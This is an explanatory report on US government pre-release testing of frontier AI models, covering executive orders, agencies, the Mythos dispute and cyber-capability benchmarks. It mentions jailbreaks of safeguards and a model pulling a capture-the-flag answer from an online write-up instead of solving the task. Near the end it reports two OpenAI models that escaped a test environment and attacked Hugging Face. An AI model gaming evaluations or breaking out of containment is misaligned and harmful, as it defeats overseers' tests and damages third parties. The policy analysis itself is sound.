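# US government review of advanced AI models before release, and the concern about military-intelligence misuse

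## What is the pre-release review, and how did it begin?

In a pre-release review, government agencies examine an artificial intelligence model before its developer makes it widely available. The practice began in the United States in 2024 and relies mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. Government testers check whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon, then tell the developer what they found. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second voluntary process, led by national security agencies, for models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

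### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The same model can draft letters, answer medical questions and repair software, so a developer cannot avoid a dangerous ability just by building the model for a harmless purpose. For example, a model that is good at fixing code is also good at finding flaws that an attacker could use.

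US officials have used different criteria to identify the models that concern them. In 2023 they used the amount of computing power that went into training. In 2024 they used performance, defining frontier models as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks, a definition quoted in ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* (2024). The 2026 order is based on a single ability, hacking, and a classified threshold.

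Most people use a frontier model over the internet, sending requests to a data centre where the developer runs it. This lets the developer watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. But anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without permission if they have enough hardware. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

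Developers also add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, from a narrow one, which gets some information out of the model in particular circumstances. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to both. Its stated strategy is to keep narrow jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and monitor use closely enough to shut down an attack that succeeds. The company wrote this while contesting a government order, so it had a motive to make narrow jailbreaks sound minor. The distinction is still useful, because a report that someone has "jailbroken" a model means little without details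 of what the model produced.

The difference between reviewing a model before and after release is clearest when its weights are public. A tester who finds a danger in an open-weight model a week after publication can do little except warn people. A model that runs on the developer's own service is easier to withdraw, but withdrawing it causes disruption that delaying its launch would not. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

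An early review also gives defenders time. If a model can find holes in a widely used operating system, the system's maintainers can use it to find and patch them before attackers have the same tool. But the few people who test a model before launch can miss flaws that a large and inventive public later finds. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, before it went on sale. By Anthropic's account, the government nonetheless came to believe that someone had found a way round the safeguards. Review before release therefore works best as an addition to later testing.

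### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA) works on signals intelligence (intercepting foreign communications) and cybersecurity. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass the classified threshold.

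The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for civilian cyber defence. It can issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies about their networks, and it helps operators outside the federal government, such as hospitals and local utilities. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government.

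The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to other countries or to foreign nationals. These controls are legally binding, whereas developers work with CAISI voluntarily. The order that led Anthropic to shut off its models came in a Commerce Department letter, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

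### From reports to testing, 2023 to 2024

The federal government began with a reporting requirement. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly, large general models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

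Companies had to report their training plans and how they secured the training process, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests. In a red-team test, people attack a model to see what harm they can get it to do. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any results they had on certain dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and models that could copy or spread themselves.

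Pending a better definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second and met a standard for how fast their machines exchanged data. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Training computation is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it indicates only roughly what a model can do.

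None of this amounted to a review. Under the reporting duty, the company gave officials its own test results, but it did not have to supply the model or wait for an answer before releasing it. Biden did tell the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and the same order led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute.

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the developers. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial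 Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the testing and did not include other frontier developers.

Two months later, the White House (2024) divided responsibilities in a National Security Memorandum on AI. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. This testing was to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning what a model might do without human direction. Where appropriate, it was also to cover risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights.

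Other agencies were to do the classified testing. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether a model could speed up offensive hacking. The Energy Department, which looks after US nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks and complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. All agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

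Biden also separated two kinds of testing. The institute would examine dangers to the public, while an agency that wanted to use a model for national security work would judge for itself whether the model was suitable.

The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided companies cooperated. The memorandum came out on 24 October 2024, so even the NSA's 120-day deadline fell in late February 2025, a month after Trump replaced Biden.

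### From safety to security, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The administration called its requirement that companies submit their safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. Trump did not replace the 2024 memorandum until June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

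In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 memorandum covered these risks too, but it also included system autonomy, privacy, discrimination and civil rights, which the new list omits.

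Lutnick also gave CAISI work that focused more on international competition. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and resist what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. It would also work with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and BIS.

Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory for Lutnick to promise both adherence to national security standards and freedom from their limits. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift across federal policy from AI safety, which includes making systems act on human values, towards AI security, which includes protecting them from cyberattack.

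The working arrangement changed less than the language. CAISI was still part of NIST and industry's main contact in government, and it still led unclassified evaluations and relied on voluntary agreements. Those agreements had become more important because the 2023 order no longer required developers that hadn't signed one to send the government their test results.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos, April 2026

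On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

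To carry out an attack, an attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method for using the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested this on flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

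They saw a similar jump on a broader set of about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one (a basic crash) to five (complete control over what the program does next). Across roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

Getting these results did not require an expert. To search real software for vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an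 operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers should expect to create similar hacking ability by making better general models, even without trying to.

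Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which was selling the model, and outsiders could not immediately check much of it. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of the flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let others confirm that it had the findings in April. Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

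Independent work supports the central claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model improved on earlier ones, with significant gains on simulated multi-stage attacks. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits. Anthropic was also most worried about this ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout, and stresses that the model could combine several small footholds into a complete attack.

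Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited group of defenders, so that they could repair important systems before models of similar ability became common. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would have to wait for better safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Such safeguards are hard to design because defenders and attackers may both ask a model to find the weak point in the same code.

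Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but by its own account the company itself decided to withhold it. Anthropic also chose the partners and set the terms. The voluntary testing agreements that NIST had announced would not have stopped a less cautious developer from selling a similar model. CIO Dive reported that the arrival of Mythos upended the White House's thinking and pushed the administration, which had scrapped the reporting duty, to consider a new role for the government in evaluating AI.

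### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the terms, which allow government evaluation before a model becomes public, assessment after release, and joint research. CAISI did not mention Mythos in the announcement, and its testing programme was already well under way.

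CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some on advanced models that their developers had not yet released. That is a substantial number for an arrangement about twenty months old. CAISI gave the figure directly after describing testing before release, assessment after release and other research, and did not break it down, so it is not a count of pre-release reviews alone.

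Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A test of the ordinary product would not separate the model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, and a thief who stole the weights could remove many of them, so officials concerned with national security want to know what the model can do without them. But testing a version without safeguards does not show how well the product on sale would resist misuse.

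Staff from across the government may take part in these evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to look at AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. In 2025 Lutnick described CAISI's role as leading unclassified evaluations, so the agreements brought the civilian testers closer to the security agencies even before the June order.

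In its announcement, CAISI described information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". It mentioned no minimum period for testing, no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and no power to delay a release, so a developer could receive a worrying result and release the model anyway.

The White House was meanwhile working on its own process. Trump postponed signing an executive order on advanced models in May and signed it in June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

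### Main events, April to October 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected defenders.
- 5 May: CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026).
- 5 June: Trump issued a new national security memorandum on AI, replacing Biden's of 2024.
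- 12 June: the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic moved to shut both off for everyone.
- 30 June: Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026).
- 1 August: the voluntary framework fell due, and a White House official called it complete in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
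- 4 August: White House staff took companies through the framework, with no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opened three tiers of access to advanced hacking abilities for qualifying security professionals.

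## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers and agencies?

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can bring a powerful model to the government before they share it with anyone else. In section 3, Trump ordered the Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for early access within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The order does not name CAISI, the NIST centre that already had testing agreements with five developers.

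### The procedure for a developer

A developer can start the process while a model is still in development by asking whether it will count as a covered frontier model. Section 3 gives agencies no power to demand a model for review and does not require companies to disclose that a model exists. Developers have a practical reason to ask early because the answer affects their launch plans. Axios reported in August that companies wanted to know in advance whether models under development were likely to qualify.

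Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. For hacking, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit for it, or moving through a simulated company network. Officials keep both the process and the passing mark secret, and share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company subject to the 2023 reporting duty could calculate from its own training run whether it had to report, but under the 2026 order it has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

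The decision belongs to the Director of the NSA, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. None of them has a veto. The order is unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether individual models meet it, or both. In the Federal Register text, the sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows a clause about where to set the threshold, while a separate clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" about a particular model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the director both jobs. The order sets no deadline for an answer on an individual model and provides no appeal. Under a closing provision common in executive orders, it also creates no right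 that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government the first of those partners. Press accounts, including those of Axios, shorten this to 30 days before release, which sounds like release to the public, but that comes later.

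Reviewers get at most thirty days, counted back from a date the developer picks, so a company could offer ten days and still comply with the order. Trump did not specify what reviewers should test in that time or what should happen if they find something alarming, and he gave them no power to extend it.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. An unreleased model of this kind is both a trade secret and a hacking tool, so a leak from a government system could cause the harm that reviewers are looking for. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also noted that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results.

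The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In April, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos Preview by itself. The order does not set criteria for choosing partners, limit their number or specify how much earlier than others they get access. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help certain organisations get covered frontier models where appropriate. His examples, which may indicate who the partners could be, are rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and government bodies.

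At the end of section 3, Trump ruled out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was nevertheless building a "de facto licensing regime".

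### A model finished on 1 March

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full 30 days. The remaining dates depend on how long the NSA takes to decide whether the model qualifies and how long trusted partners have it before everyone else. The order doesn't set either period. The table shows one case in which the developer asked early and has the NSA's decision by 1 March, and another in which the decision takes two more weeks. Both cases use a 30-day head start for the partners, for illustration only.

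| Stage | Answer ready on 1 March | Answer takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | 1 March | 15 March |
| Release to trusted partners | 31 March | 14 April |
| Release to the public | 30 April | 14 May |

These dates are not legal limits. A developer that offered only ten days of access could reach its trusted partners on 11 March and the public a day later. If the NSA decided that the model did not qualify, section 3 would give the developer no reason to wait. The delay could also be much longer than the 30 days in the headlines. If trusted partners had exclusive access to the model for three months from 31 March, the public would get it at the end of June.

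### From 90 days to 30

Trump came within hours of signing a different version. The White House reportedly sent a draft to company representatives late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that under the draft, developers would voluntarily share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, and would also give access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) reported that the NSA would run classified evaluations. The National Cyber Director would have designed the framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. The signed order gives that job to the three departments, and the director is one of the officials they consult.

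A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that it reflected growing confidence inside government. The official said that in earlier evaluations companies had done a lot of "hand holding" and explained what they expected a model to do, but that agencies now felt ready to test the model themselves.

On 21 May Trump called off the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that the order could hurt American companies competing with China, according to The Daily Signal. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named three opponents of the draft: Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. OpenAI reportedly supported it. Musk's reported opposition was probably not to government testing itself, since his company xAI had signed up to voluntary testing by CAISI earlier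 that month.

Security agencies wanted 90 days and industry wanted 14, according to Particle News (2026). Particle is a news aggregator, so its summary is weaker evidence than the original reporting on the 90-day draft. If the 14-day figure is right, Trump settled much closer to industry's position than to the agencies'.

The draft order, as Axios described it, gave the government at least 90 days with a model before its public release. The signed order gives it at most 30 days before release to trusted partners. The agencies therefore lost guaranteed time with the model, but the public may not get models any sooner, because nobody has fixed how long the trusted-partner stage lasts. Under the draft, a participating developer that finished a model on 1 March could not have released it to the public before 30 May. Under the signed order, the same developer could give the government the full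 30 days and still launch almost two months sooner. But if trusted partners then had the model to themselves for more than 60 days, the public would wait longer than the draft's minimum.

### Turning findings into patches

In section 2 of the order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants do not interfere with each other, confirms that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Section 3 does not require model reviewers to send the clearinghouse what they find. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have roles under both sections, so reviewers have an obvious place to report any flaws.

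The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days after Trump's deadline, under the name GOLD EAGLE. It did not name the participating companies, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for records about the clearinghouse and the August framework. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE protections from liability and disclosure. A senior official acknowledged that unless Congress renewed that law, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". When Protect Democracy filed its brief on 1 September, the law was due to expire at the end of the month, and the Senate had passed an extension only to 11 December. Funding was also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not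 specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 budget year.

### What is known of the August framework

Officials have said little about the voluntary framework, mostly anonymously, and none of the statements below describes its terms. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an official confirmed a meeting with industry would follow the next day. In September an official said that work with industry on "implementation" was continuing.

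The rest comes from reporters' conversations with people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, met the Office of the National Cyber Director on 4 August. But in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

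Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that those who did see the document could not scan or photograph it and are now relying largely on memory. The document's status is also a little unclear, because the official called it "complete" while participants were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the government's message to companies as "you know what I mean". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that the framework excludes open-weight models for now, although officials told companies they might add them later.

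This definition is looser than the test in the order, which is based on measured hacking ability. The two could work together: companies could use the loose definition to judge when to come forward, and the classified threshold would then determine whether a model qualifies. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do work this way without the text.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. Reviewers can learn more about the product people will use from a nearly finished model than from an early version, but the developer then has less time to fix any problems they find.

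During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own. If he is right, the restriction could be expensive, since companies use unreleased models in their own work, but it would also cover internal use, which many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

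Axios reported in September that the framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release. The omission drew attention because in July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. A pre-release review might not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models at the time.

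The government has not named the trusted partners or said whether they might include foreign governments. Semafor reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

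The White House meanwhile made public a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement's four points focus on independent audits and companies' internal controls, so it does not supply the missing terms of government access.

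### The dispute over secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing, Mitchell reported. The security argument is strongest for the benchmark. If the NSA published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. A published threshold would also show foreign governments how much hacking ability the US government considers dangerous, which could guide their own work. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could aim to score just below the threshold.

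That last possibility is less worrying if the benchmark measures real ability, because a developer that stays below the threshold has built a weaker hacking tool. The danger is a model that does badly on the published tasks but well against real targets. Secrecy makes such a model harder to build deliberately, but doesn't rule it out, because officials may share assessments with the developers that have the most reason to game the test.

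The argument is much harder to apply to the procedure than to the benchmark. "There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Trump made a similar distinction in the order, classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But the order does not require the framework to be published. The document is still changing, but agencies regularly publish rules and amend them later, so this explains a delay better than a decision never to publish.

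On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They did not say whether the "standards" should include the threshold, which is the part the government has the best reason to keep secret.

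The groups' first concern was accountability. They wrote that the framework gives the government the earliest view of powerful technology and could let it restrict the public's access. They also argued that Congress needs the text while it considers its own AI legislation. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had reportedly asked the White House for the criteria it uses to evaluate models.

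The groups' other main argument was that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left such developers out of its discussions. Nolan found that some of them fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". However, a company outside the framework also avoids a review that might delay its launch, and sources told Axios that many developers with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it anyway. Secrecy more clearly harms a company whose next model might qualify but which nobody has briefed. That company may decline to take part because it does not know what it would be agreeing to, and since the review is voluntary, its model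 would then go unreviewed.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The comparison supports publishing the procedure more than publishing the tests, because American bank regulators publish their rules but keep their examination ratings of individual banks confidential.

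Some critics have used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a request for the framework and argued that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records released by the end of that month. It argued that new models were already going through the review, and that outsiders could not examine the rules in time to affect those releases.

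The trusted partners present a narrower problem, and probably the easiest to fix. A company with partner status can repair its systems, and learn what the next generation of models can do, before its competitors. The government was using the category before the framework existed. In June, after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, an undisclosed group of trusted partners got Mythos 5 back before other customers did. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new models to partners that officials had vetted. Protect Democracy notes that the public did not learn who these partners were or how anyone qualified. An organisation left off the list cannot tell whether officials rejected it or never considered it.

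In October, Liu proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The criteria might, for example, admit companies that run electricity grids or maintain widely used software, provided they can keep a dangerous model secure. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark or the threshold. The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger, because a public list would show attackers which companies they could steal an unreleased hacking tool from.

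## How can a test before release show that a model is dangerous?

Reviewers need two tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. The first measures what the model can do with its safeguards reduced, so reviewers remove obstacles and push it as far as they can. The second checks whether someone using the released product could get it to do the same, so reviewers leave every safeguard on and try to trick the model into helping with something it should refuse.

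The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified. The nearest public substitutes are evaluations by CAISI and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models before release. The NSA may use different tasks or a different threshold, but it faces the same practical problems.

### Ability and safeguards

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the best American models. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks during the tests, so users could probably make use of most of its hacking ability.

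In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened practice network on every attempt with its safeguards disabled. OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An ordinary customer may therefore get far less help with hacking than the AISI result suggests.

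Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and it gives approved security professionals a more permissive version. A tester who opens a new account sees only one of these sets of safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of 6.2) refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards clearly improved, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much damage someone could do with the answers that got through. That depends on the model's ability, and Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol.

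### From puzzles to real software

Evaluators often start with capture-the-flag tasks. They hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to find a weakness, exploit it and submit the string, which a computer can check. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI capped each attempt at the harder tasks at 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which limited how long the model could work.

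A model can submit a correct flag without hacking anything. CAISI read transcripts of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the solution from the internet. In one, the model downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag printed in it. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but the test then probably understates how much the model could do for an attacker, because real attackers use the internet to read research and download tools.

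Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to build a working exploit. Evaluators record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. The top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

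ExploitBench soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, so a later model can't score higher even if it is much better at hacking.

ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it also doesn't test whether the model can find one. Evaluators can test that by having a model search current software for unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems. Similarly, AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and fixed several real ones.

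When a test asks a model to find unpublished software flaws, the results are hard to fake because the model cannot look up or memorise the answers. But if it finds three flaws in a database program, nobody knows how many others it missed, which makes the test hard to score.

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, using a method inspired by the statistics of exam scoring. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

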